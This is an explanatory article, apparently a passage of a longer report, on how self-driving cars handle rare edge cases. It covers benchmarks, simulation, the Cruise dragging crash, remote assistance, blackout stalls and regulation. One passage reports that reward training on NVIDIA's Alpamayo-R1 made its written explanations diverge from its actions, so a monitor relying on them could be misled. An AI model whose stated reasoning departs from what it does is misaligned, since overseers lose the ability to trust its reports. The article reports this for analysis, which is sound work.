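Cases this common would make the base-rate problem less severe. If 0.03% of kilometres contained a surprise, the check in the earlier example would detect about 28 surprises for every 100 false alarms. But many scenes in the dataset are difficult without making the car's picture wrong.

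The published search criteria include flooded roads, closures for construction and interactions with rails, but they don't mention movable bridges. Many of the search rules rely on labels from Waymo's own detection, tracking and prediction software, so the search could miss objects that this software missed. Waymo also used Gemini to look for unusual objects and selected some scenes by hand, which should recover some of those objects.

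To score a driving model on the dataset, human raters give three possible paths in each scene up to 10 points. If the model's path is close enough to one of them, it gets that path's points. Otherwise, its score falls quickly:

score = rater's points × 0.1^(d − 1), for d above 1

Here d is the distance from the rated path divided by the distance allowed. For a car going 40 km/h or more, the allowance after three seconds is 1 metre sideways and 4 metres forwards or backwards. The final score can't fall below 4, even if the model turns right when every rated path turns left.

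The best model that Xu and colleagues describe, Poutine, averaged 7.99, but an average doesn't show how often the model was badly wrong. A model that scored 8.4 in nine scenes out of ten and 4 in the tenth would average 7.96. A model can also score badly for being cautious. If all the rated paths keep a constant speed and a model brakes gently at 2 metres per second squared, it will be 9 metres behind them after three seconds, far enough to get the minimum score.

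The test is also open-loop, meaning that the model's choices don't change what happens next. A small steering error can't put the car in a worse position a second later. In a closed-loop simulation, the car follows the path the model chose, and the model has to respond to the new view.

### Generating scenes that nobody recorded

Recorded drives contain few open bridges, so developers also invent scenes. Waymo built its scenario generator on Genie 3, a Google DeepMind model that creates interactive 3D environments. The generator produces camera images and lidar data. Engineers can change the car's actions, rearrange the road and other traffic, or set the weather and time of day with a written description. They can also convert an ordinary dashcam video into a simulation of what all of Waymo's cameras and lidar would record.

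To test how a car handles an open drawbridge, engineers could start with a video of the lowered bridge, simulate the gates coming down and the span rising, and repeat the approach at night and in rain. The generator would also have to produce accurate sensor data. Its knowledge comes largely from video, and Waymo trained it further to produce lidar data. If it filled the gap in the road with plausible lidar echoes from a road surface, a car could pass or fail the test for the wrong reason. The Decoder's *Waymo taps Google Deepmind's Genie 3 to simulate driving scenarios* notes that Waymo's announcement included no benchmark results or independent evaluation.

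A reconstructed scene is more faithful to the original drive than a generated one, but less flexible. It can look wrong when the simulated car moves too far from the recorded route, because the cameras never captured the view from there. The chip company NVIDIA is developing a generator called OmniDreams partly to remove this limit. It can generate the view after a right turn even if the recorded car went straight. But the more of a scene it generates, the more the developers need to check that real sensors would record something similar.

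Waymo's announcement in February 2026 included a simulated cul-de-sac under still floodwater, with floating furniture. Two months later, a current carried away one of its cars in San Antonio. DoNews' *世界模型在自动驾驶应用，为什么卡在施工道路？* (2026), an opinion column, argues that Waymo's flood and work-zone recalls undermine the hope of listing every rare case in advance, because familiar conditions can combine with speed, traffic and temporary signs in ways that training didn't cover. It recommends that companies turn each real failure into new training data and tests more quickly, rather than abandon simulation.

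### Driving models that give reasons

Some developers hope that a model that can reason about strange scenes will need fewer examples of them. *Alpamayo-R1* (2025) describes an NVIDIA model that takes camera images and the car's recent motion, writes a short explanation of what the car should do and why, and plans a path for about the next six seconds. NVIDIA trained it on 700,000 video segments with explanations that link driving decisions to things visible in the scene.

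In one test scene, an early version of the model missed construction barriers and described normal traffic. NVIDIA then trained the model by rewarding explanations that another AI model graded highly. After this training, NVIDIA's model correctly identified the construction area and gave a reason to move right. An explanation like the early version's could help a monitor detect a wrong picture, because the text would show that the model had missed the barriers.

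A monitor can use the car's written explanation to detect errors only if the explanation matches the car's action. Before NVIDIA added training with rewards, the two matched in 62% of cases. Rewarding only better explanations raised their scores but reduced the match to 53%. When NVIDIA also rewarded consistency, the match rose to 85%. Even then, a monitor that relied on the explanations would be misled fairly often.

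In 75 difficult simulated scenes, NVIDIA compared Alpamayo-R1 with a version that produced no explanations. The car left the drivable area in 17% of scenes (±3 percentage points) without explanations and 11% (±2) with them. Close encounters with other road users fell from 4% to 3%, but the margins were too wide to show a real improvement. The average distance between incidents that were the car's own fault hardly changed, from 0.86 to 0.87 kilometres. Other traffic followed its recorded path and didn't react to the car.

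The newer Alpamayo 2 Super has 34 billion parameters and can use seven cameras. NVIDIA reports a closed-loop score of 1.50 ± 0.13 on 913 scenes, compared with 1.37 ± 0.10 for the smaller Alpamayo 1.5. If those margins are standard errors and the two results are independent, the difference of 0.13 is smaller than its standard error of about 0.16.

KE:SAI's *Learning to Drive in a Day* (2026) describes a much smaller, camera-only model that scored ahead of Alpamayo 1 and 1.5 in the same simulator. It has 68 million parameters, and its developers trained it in under a day on eight graphics processors. A model can therefore get a high simulation score without billions of parameters, though this doesn't show that explanations are useless. The training method may matter more, or the simulator may not test the unusual scenes where reasoning would help most.

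There is little public evidence that these gains carry over to roads. NVIDIA drove Alpamayo-R1 in a real car and found that it responded in 99 milliseconds, during which a car at 72 km/h travels 2 metres. That shows the model is fast enough, but not that it has fewer accidents. NVIDIA's *Taking Alpamayo to New Heights with Driving Foundation Models and Closed-Loop Training* says that training in closed-loop simulation exposes errors that build up over time, which recorded data can't reveal. This should bring training closer to real driving, although the simulated traffic and sensor data can still be wrong.

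A convincing test would use the simulator to predict how often a new version will fail at, say, lane closures, then compare the prediction with that version's record on the road. Waymo's work-zone update in June 2026 offered a chance to do this. Its cars entered closed lanes again that autumn, but Waymo hasn't published what its simulations predicted.

### Will new edge cases ever run out?

Koopman argues that each rare event is unlikely to appear in the training data, but that there are so many kinds that their combined risk remains large. He compares the problem to studying a lottery by buying a million tickets, which would probably teach you nothing about the jackpot. He adds that the world keeps changing and that ordinary things can combine in new ways.

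How often a car meets something unfamiliar depends on how many kinds of rare event there are. Suppose a car meets a rare event every 1,000 kilometres. If there are 1,000 equally likely kinds, a fleet that drives 320 million kilometres, roughly Waymo's total, will meet each one about 320 times. If there are a million kinds, it will probably never meet 73% of them. In that case, even if engineers prepared the car for every kind the fleet had met, it would still meet an unfamiliar one about every 1,400 kilometres.

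Attempts to fix a known problem can also fail. Koopman cites a school district's unsuccessful attempt to help train Waymo's cars to stop for school buses. He speculates that end-to-end training makes bad behaviour hard to remove.

The main reply is that a good model doesn't need to train on every case. GamesBeat's *Nvidia unveils Alpamayo family of open AI models for autonomous vehicles* reports NVIDIA's view that models need to reason safely about cause and effect in situations outside their training. A model that had learned to stop when it couldn't confirm the road ahead could handle an open drawbridge, a collapsed bridge and a construction pit without training on each. A few hundred such lessons might be enough for the million kinds of event in the calculation.

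The right response is also often simpler than the scene. Bloomfield and Rushby describe the argument that last-second safety systems needn't identify every cause of an accident, because they can do little except brake or steer away. This supports the reply to Koopman only if the software detects the danger. Waymo says its car in San Antonio did detect the floodwater but drove on, so generalising to new scenes wouldn't necessarily have saved it.

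Companies also disagree about how to find the remaining cases. According to Electrek, Waymo argues that the hardest ones appear only when no human is there to catch the mistakes, while Tesla expects to learn from millions of cars with drivers. Tesla's fleet can collect far more unusual scenes. But when a driver brakes early, as Xing did at the railway crossing, the company has to use simulation to find out whether the car would have stopped by itself.

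Koopman's claim that edge cases will persist is hard to disprove because of how he defines them. He counts anything under-represented in training as an edge case, even if it is common on the road, and says that any mistake without an equipment fault must involve one. By that definition, edge cases will last as long as the software makes mistakes. His claim that there are too many kinds of rare event for training to cover them all is easier to test. If models generalise well, the rate of dangerous mistakes in situations new to the fleet should fall much faster than the fleet can encounter those situations one by one.

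The floods, railway gates and lane closures of 2025 and 2026 show that current systems haven't yet generalised reliably even to familiar hazards. They don't settle the argument, because engineers could have foreseen all of them. Koopman thinks robotaxis will need human help with unfamiliar scenes for a long time, but he warns that machine learning tends to be overconfident in those scenes, so a car may not ask for the help it needs.

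## Slowing, stopping and asking for help

When a self-driving car detects that its picture of the road may be wrong, it can slow down, leave more room, take another route, ask a person for help, pull over or stop where it is. The later responses generally disrupt traffic more, and pulling over or stopping in place can put people in danger.

### From slowing down to stopping in the lane

A conservative default is a rule that picks the cautious action when there is doubt. Companies publish little about the mildest ones, in which a car slows down or drops back from the vehicle ahead without asking for help, as Waymo's cars now do in a possible work zone. The car may also turn away from a blocked street by itself, or people may change its route, as when Waymo kept its fleet off roads likely to flood.

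The stronger responses are better documented because Senator Ed Markey asked seven companies in February 2026 how they use remote assistance, in which a person elsewhere advises the car. According to *Aurora Responses to Request for Information* (Interiano, 2026), Aurora's driverless trucks request advice about situations such as an unusual road closure. If nobody answers, the truck makes a safe manoeuvre, such as pulling off the freeway.

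Waymo's cars request help in ambiguous situations even when the software could confidently continue. According to Waymo's letter to Markey, the cars usually resolve the question before anyone answers. Cars from Motional, another robotaxi company, stop first and then send a proposed plan to the agent, who can approve it or suggest another, such as two lane changes to get around a blocked pickup area. If the connection fails, the car moves to a safe position and stops by itself.

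A car that can't reach the side of the road has to stop in its lane. For fast roads, Waymo has a tool that lets a specially trained agent prompt the stopped car to move onto the shoulder at 2 mph. In February, Waymo said it had never used the tool outside training.

Pulling over and stopping in the lane can both count as a minimal risk condition. To reach one, the car has to choose a place, check that the way there is clear, drive there and stay stopped. It does all this with the same world model whose errors may have caused the problem.

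### How fast is slow enough?

Slowing down usually does the least harm, and the stopping-distance formula from the drawbridge example gives the speed at which a car has slowed enough. Suppose the software can confirm d metres of road ahead. The car must be able to stop within that distance:

vτ + v² / (2a) = d

Here τ is the delay, and v and a are the speed and deceleration as before. Multiplying by 2a gives v² + 2aτv − 2ad = 0, and the positive solution of this quadratic equation is the highest safe speed:

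v = −aτ + √(a²τ² + 2ad)

With hard braking at 6 metres per second squared, a half-second delay and 30 metres of confirmed road, v is about 16 metres per second, or 58 km/h. Other distances give these limits:

| Confirmed road ahead | Highest speed, dry road | Highest speed with half the braking |
|---|---|---|
| 5 m | 19 km/h | 15 km/h |
| 15 m | 39 km/h | 29 km/h |
| 30 m | 58 km/h | 43 km/h |
| 60 m | 86 km/h | 63 km/h |

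Doubling the confirmed distance from 30 to 60 metres raises the limit by only about half, because braking distance grows with the square of the speed.

A car's safe speed depends on how far ahead its software can confirm the road, which may be much less than how far its camera can see. The lidar in the drawbridge example can't reliably detect a 1-metre gap until the car is 23 metres away, so a car that has to stop for such gaps should go no faster than 50 km/h. If the software can assess floodwater from camera images only within 5 metres, the limit is 19 km/h.

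Following the rule strictly would make a car a hazard on some roads. If it could confirm only 60 metres of road ahead, it would drive at 86 km/h on a freeway where the traffic behind is doing 105 km/h. Engineers can reduce this problem by fitting longer-range sensors or by letting the car use other good evidence that the road is there, such as a lorry having just driven over it without trouble.

### A following rule that needs something to follow

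Keeping more distance has a formula of its own. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, proposed a set of rules called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, or RSS. They worked at Mobileye, which makes driver-assistance systems. The rule for following another vehicle in the same lane sets a minimum gap:

gap = v₁ρ + ½cρ² + (v₁ + cρ)² / (2b₁) − v₂² / (2b₂)

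The car behind has speed v₁ and response time ρ, and the vehicle ahead has speed v₂. The rule assumes the worst case, in which the car behind speeds up at its maximum rate c during the response time and then brakes at only b₁, the gentlest braking the rule allows, while the vehicle ahead brakes as hard as it can, at b₂. If the formula gives a negative result, the minimum gap is zero.

Suppose both vehicles are travelling at 20 metres per second, ρ is half a second, c is 2 metres per second squared, b₁ is 4 and b₂ is 8. The required gap is 10 + 0.25 + 55.1 − 25, or about 40 metres. If the vehicle ahead is standing still, the last term is zero and the gap grows to about 65 metres.

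At an open drawbridge with no vehicle ahead, the RSS rule on following distance requires no gap, so the car could drive off the edge at any speed without breaking the rule. Other parts of RSS cover lane changes, right of way and people hidden from view, but these also concern collisions with other road users.

If the system reports free space, the software can easily close the gap in the rule by treating the end of the confirmed road as the back of a parked car. With v₂ at zero and no acceleration during the response time, the RSS formula becomes the stopping-distance formula, so one check can cover both a lorry and a hole. Abuelsamid (2024), in *Automated Driving Isn't Magic and Shouldn't Be Treated as Such*, notes that an IEEE engineering standard has since incorporated RSS and argues that every automated driving system should have something like it. Such a rule would be worthwhile, but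 it wouldn't help at an open drawbridge unless it also covered missing road.

### The pull-over that dragged a pedestrian

On the evening of 2 October 2023 in San Francisco, a human driver hit a woman who had stopped in a crosswalk. The impact threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi in the next lane. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) reconstructs what happened from the investigation reports that Cruise commissioned.

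Cruise's software had tracked the woman for more than half a minute. Almost two seconds before the other car hit her, the software forecast paths for her and that car that were consistent with a collision, but it did not account for that possibility. This was a prediction failure. She entered the robotaxi's lane about 6.6 metres ahead of it. Braking at that moment would have avoided hitting her, but the software took another half a second to send the braking command, and the robotaxi hit her at 18.6 mph (30 km/h).

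The robotaxi stopped in less than two seconds, with the woman underneath. Its software wrongly classified the crash as a side impact, and a twentieth of a second after stopping, the car started to pull over. It dragged her about 20 feet (6 metres) at up to 7.7 mph. It stopped again only because her body was making a wheel slip, which the software registered as a fault in the car's motion. Otherwise it might have continued for up to 100 feet. She survived with severe injuries.

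The dragging began with a perception failure. A side camera recorded the woman's legs throughout, and the software briefly detected them but never classified or tracked them. The software inferred a minor side collision instead, and pulling over would have been a sensible response to that.

Remote staff connected to the car within five seconds of the impact and could tell from a video clip that it had hit someone, but by then the car was already moving again. In *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* (2024), Koopman argues that waiting for their confirmation would have avoided the dragging entirely. The timing supports this, and staying stopped for a few more seconds on a street with a 25 mph limit would have done very little harm.

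Waymo's response to a later crash in Santa Monica was closer to what Koopman recommends. According to the NTSB, one of its cars braked from 17 mph, hit a student and stopped in its lane almost immediately. A remote agent called 911 and later directed the car to the kerb. The student had walked to the kerb with minor injuries, so the case doesn't show whether the software would have detected someone trapped underneath.

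### Standing still on a freeway

Remaining stopped in a traffic lane can also be fatal. In October 2025, two Tesla Model 3s were stopped in freeway lanes when other vehicles hit them, and both drivers died, according to Popa (2026), in *Tesla's driver assist faces new pressure after two fatal crashes*. At about 9.25 p.m. on 6 October, a lorry clipped the first car in the centre lane of Interstate 4 in Florida and pushed it into a second lorry. Just after 3 a.m. on 31 October, a large pickup struck the other car from behind on Loop 202 in Mesa, Arizona.

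In August 2026, Electrek matched the crashes to reports Tesla had filed with NHTSA. Both reports list the car's speed as 0 mph and a driver assistance system as "verified engaged". Tesla redacted the account of each crash, the software version and the field about the system's operating area as confidential business information.

The cause of the stops therefore remains undisclosed. The software may have braked for an obstacle that wasn't there, which would be a perception failure. The driver may have stopped responding, and some driver assistance systems are designed to stop the car when that happens. The driver may have braked, or the car may have broken down. These causes call for different remedies, so the redactions matter for safety as well as for blame.

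A freeway lane is a bad place to stop at night because approaching vehicles may not be able to stop in time. Suppose a lorry is travelling at 65 mph and is 100 metres from a stationary car when its driver realises the car isn't moving. If the driver takes 1.5 seconds to react and the lorry brakes at 4 metres per second squared, it needs about 149 metres to stop. It would hit the car at 44 mph (71 km/h).

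The usual definition of a minimal risk condition doesn't rule out such a stop. Koopman points out that, despite the name, the remaining risk need not be minimal. The legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith wants the definition to include a minimum standard. His *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* argues that a system which simply pauses in a live lane, where a human driver wouldn't, should arguably count as Level 3 instead of Level 4. That would give companies a reason to design better fallbacks, although a car with a failed motor may have no choice about where it stops.

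### What a remote assistant can do

Remote assistants mostly answer questions, approve the car's plans or suggest a path. Nearly all the companies told Markey that their assistants can't drive the car. Tesla's can, as a last resort, but they may take over only when the car is stopped or moving at 2 mph or less, and may then drive it at up to 10 mph.

Passengers can't always tell whether remote staff are steering the car or only suggesting a path, because the two can feel the same. Staff seemed to steer a stranded Waymo remotely in San Francisco's November storm, but they may only have suggested a path that the car then drove.

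Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) gives the typical one-way delay between car and agent as 150 milliseconds for agents in the United States and 250 for those abroad. Senator Markey's staff compared the companies in *Remote Back Seat Operators* and found average one-way delays of about 80 to 300 milliseconds, though Aurora and Tesla gave no figures. His office considers these delays a serious risk and cites research suggesting that 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous.

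When a car asks a person for advice, the time the person takes to answer matters much more than the network delay. Waymo says an answer takes a matter of seconds. At 20 metres per second, a car covers 100 metres in five seconds, and a network delay of 250 milliseconds in each direction accounts for only 10 of those metres. A car at that speed needs 43 metres to stop, so at an open drawbridge it has to brake before it asks for advice.

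A person can also give the wrong answer. On 12 January 2026 in Austin, an empty Waymo stopped for a school bus that was picking up children with its red lights flashing and its stop arms out. The car asked an agent in Michigan whether this was a school bus with active signals. The agent replied "No", and the car drove past the bus, according to the NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). Five other vehicles passed it, and there was no crash.

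Markey's office argues that this casts doubt on the companies' assurance that their cars reject dangerous advice, and it does, at least for this kind of advice. A car can reject a path that would hit a detected cyclist, but it has a harder time rejecting the answer to a question it asked because it was unsure. The office also asks whether a slow connection or the lack of a US driving licence contributed. Neither seems likely, because the agent was in Michigan and the bus was still displaying its stop arms when the car drove off.

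Software should treat the answer as strong evidence that can still be wrong. In the drawbridge example, a suspicious lidar reading raised the chance of an open bridge to 17%, or odds of 20 to 99. Suppose an agent looks at the camera images and replies that the road is clear, and that agents get such questions wrong 1% of the time whether the bridge is open or closed. The odds become:

20/99 × 0.01/0.99 = 0.002, or a probability of about 0.2%

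That is still 20 times the 0.01% break-even point used there, so the car should creep forward for a better view or ask a second person before crossing.

Every company refused to tell Markey how often its cars get human help. Waymo argues that the raw number of requests doesn't matter because its cars resolve the vast majority before anyone answers. That is a fair objection, but Waymo could instead publish how often an answer changes what the car does, how often the answer is wrong and how long the slowest answers take.

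### When hundreds of cars ask at once

About 70 Waymo agents are on duty at any time for a fleet of 3,000 cars, according to the company's February figures. That could be plenty on an ordinary day. If each car raised one false alarm every three days, as in the earlier example of a robotaxi's warning system, the fleet would make about 1,000 needless requests a day, fewer than one a minute. Remote support is much more vulnerable when one event confuses hundreds of cars at once.

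On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to about a third of San Francisco, and traffic lights went dark. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes send an agent a request for confirmation. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but that a spike in requests caused a backlog and left some cars waiting in the road.

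Waymo's data show 1,593 stoppages, according to The Voice of San Francisco. KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) adds that each lasted at least two minutes. Both KQED and the city's transportation authority, the SFCTA, give 1,593 as the number of cars, but a Waymo spokesperson said just over 800 cars entered the area, so some must have stalled more than once.

Waymo's crews and tow trucks retrieved 62 cars, and first responders had to move two more. The SFCTA reports that stalled Waymos delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, one of them the substation fire. The city's emergency staff called Waymo's hotline 31 times and once spent 53 minutes on hold.

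The total number of crossings doesn't explain the backlog. The 7,000 crossings averaged about 11 a minute over about eleven hours. Even if every crossing had led to a request and each request had taken a minute, 11 agents could have kept up. The requests may have come in bursts or taken much longer than usual, or too few agents may have had the right certification. Cars stuck in the gridlock may also have sent requests about other problems.

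A short burst of requests can cause long delays. Suppose 20 agents each handle one request a minute, but 30 requests arrive every minute. After 20 minutes, 200 cars are waiting, and the newest will wait ten minutes. Those cars block others, which may then ask for help too. Smith suspects that poor systems for sorting and assigning requests can make this cycle worse, and he noticed that some of the stalled Waymos were blocking each other.

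In Fortune (2025), Koopman called the blackout an "operational management failure" and said the cars' software didn't appear to have failed. That seems right for the stops themselves, since the cars asked for help as designed. But making so many cars depend on the same small group of people was also a design decision.

Waymo responded by giving its cars information about power cuts so that they cross dark junctions more decisively. Making the cars less cautious there is sensible, because thousands of crossings had gone well. The change won't help when something other than a power cut confuses the cars.

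Crowds and road closures after the fireworks at the Golden Gate Bridge left dozens of Waymos stalled in traffic on 4 July 2026, according to The Next Web's *Waymo's robotaxis stalled, snarled traffic, and drove into fireworks on July 4* (2026). Some drove off when the road cleared, but others ran out of charge while idling, and crews had to tow them away. Because idling drains the battery, a stopped car can't wait indefinitely and should move out of the way while it still can.

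The Waymo that stalled for 45 minutes at the canal bridge in Venice had an intact road ahead, unlike a car at an open drawbridge. A witness described it moving forward, backing away and trying again. CleanTechnica guesses that the software treated the boats passing underneath as possible obstacles. If so, this was a perception failure, and repeating the same approach was unlikely to fix it. After two or three failed attempts, the car should have asked for help or turned round. Nobody has published whether it asked, or whether an agent suggested crossing and the car refused.

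These stalls are more disruptive than a needless stop at a puddle because they last longer. A conservative default should therefore have a time limit, after which the car has to try something else.

### Pressure from regulators

On 8 July 2026, NHTSA's administrator, Jonathan Morrison, wrote to the developers of driverless cars about what he called a disturbing trend of cars interfering with police and other emergency crews. The letter (NHTSA, 2026) calls a car that can't safely interact with these crews "a danger to the general public". Axios' *Waymo called on the carpet for emergency scene responses* (2026) describes Waymo as the obvious target, although the letter names no company.

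Morrison rejected the excuse that emergency scenes are rare edge cases. He described the fault as a "functional insufficiency", an engineering term for a system that works as designed but isn't good enough for the situation. NHTSA said it would meet with developers by the end of the month and use its enforcement powers if they didn't address serious problems.

NHTSA's complaint covers two opposite errors. Some cars drove into emergency scenes, while others blocked ambulances and firefighters, at least sometimes because they had stopped. Making the cars stop more readily would reduce the first error but could worsen the second. To reduce both, the cars have to recognise an emergency scene from a distance and keep a path open.

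California has gone further by requiring companies, since 1 July 2026, to answer an emergency phone line within 30 seconds and direct their cars to leave or avoid an area within two minutes of an official request. Governor Gavin Newsom signed another law, Senate Bill 1246, on 30 September. Most of it takes effect on 1 July 2028, according to Legal 500's *California Enacts New Emergency Response Requirements For Autonomous Vehicle Manufacturers* (2026).

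Under SB 1246, companies must have enough communications capacity for the maximum number of remote sessions that could run at once. They must also send local technicians to cars that block traffic, and tell local governments where their cars are during a fleetwide failure. Anyone who drives a car remotely must be in the United States and hold a licence valid in California. If a car blocks emergency crews for more than 30 minutes, local governments can seek up to $10,000 for each vehicle.

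The capacity rule addresses the right problem, but a fast network won't shorten the queue if too few people answer. The technicians would probably have helped more in the December blackout. The penalty would have covered the 40-minute ambulance delay, but not a car that holds up a fire engine for ten minutes, though that can also be fatal. Companies will also have to record obstructions and response times, and the California DMV will publish quarterly summaries for each company. That should make it easier to measure the harm caution causes.

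### What a good average can hide

Waymo's cautious cars crash far less often than human drivers. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research organisation funded by insurers, found 68% fewer crashes per mile in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin, based on data from 2021 to 2024 (*Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people*, July 2026).

The main difficulty was making the two groups comparable. Robotaxi companies had to report even minor scrapes to NHTSA, whereas about half of all crashes involving human drivers go unreported. The researchers removed duplicates and incidents that weren't real crashes on public roads. They then judged, from the damage, injuries and type of impact, which of the remaining 736 crashes a reasonable person would have reported to the police. About 22% qualified. Of these, 64 involved Waymos with nobody supervising, which had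 driven about 50 million miles:

64 / 50 = 1.28 crashes per million miles

Smart Cities Dive gives the human rate as 4.06, which makes Waymo's 68% lower. Even if the researchers had wrongly excluded half of the driverless crashes that belonged in the count, Waymo's rate would double to 2.56 and still be 37% below the human rate. Injury crashes were 81% less frequent. Results varied by city, with 76% fewer crashes in Phoenix, 35% fewer in San Francisco and 4% more in Austin, where the sample was small.

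Other vehicles rear-ended Waymos 40% less often per mile than they rear-ended human-driven cars. This suggests that the Waymos' cautious braking doesn't simply replace other crashes with rear-end collisions, though the figure doesn't rule out harm from individual stops like those on the freeways.

The comparison has limits. Domonoske (2026), in *Are robotaxis finally here?*, points out that the human drivers include drunk and reckless ones, and that many safety experts want a higher standard, such as professional drivers. The data end before Waymo opened freeway rides to the public and before the floods and lane closures of 2026. Stalls count only if somebody crashes, so an ambulance that waits 40 minutes behind a Waymo has no effect on the crash rate.

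An average crash rate is also a poor measure of how safely a car handles rare road conditions. Suppose a Waymo meets an open drawbridge once every million miles, or 50 times in the miles IIHS studied, and drives off one in ten of them. That would add five crashes to the 64 and raise the rate to 1.38 per million miles. Waymo would still have 66% fewer crashes than human drivers, despite a risk at open drawbridges that no sensible passenger would accept.

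Even with no failures in those 50 encounters, the true failure rate could still be as high as 6%, at 95% confidence. Ordinary driving produces too few encounters to measure this risk well, so the company would have to count them separately and add tests on closed courses and in simulation.
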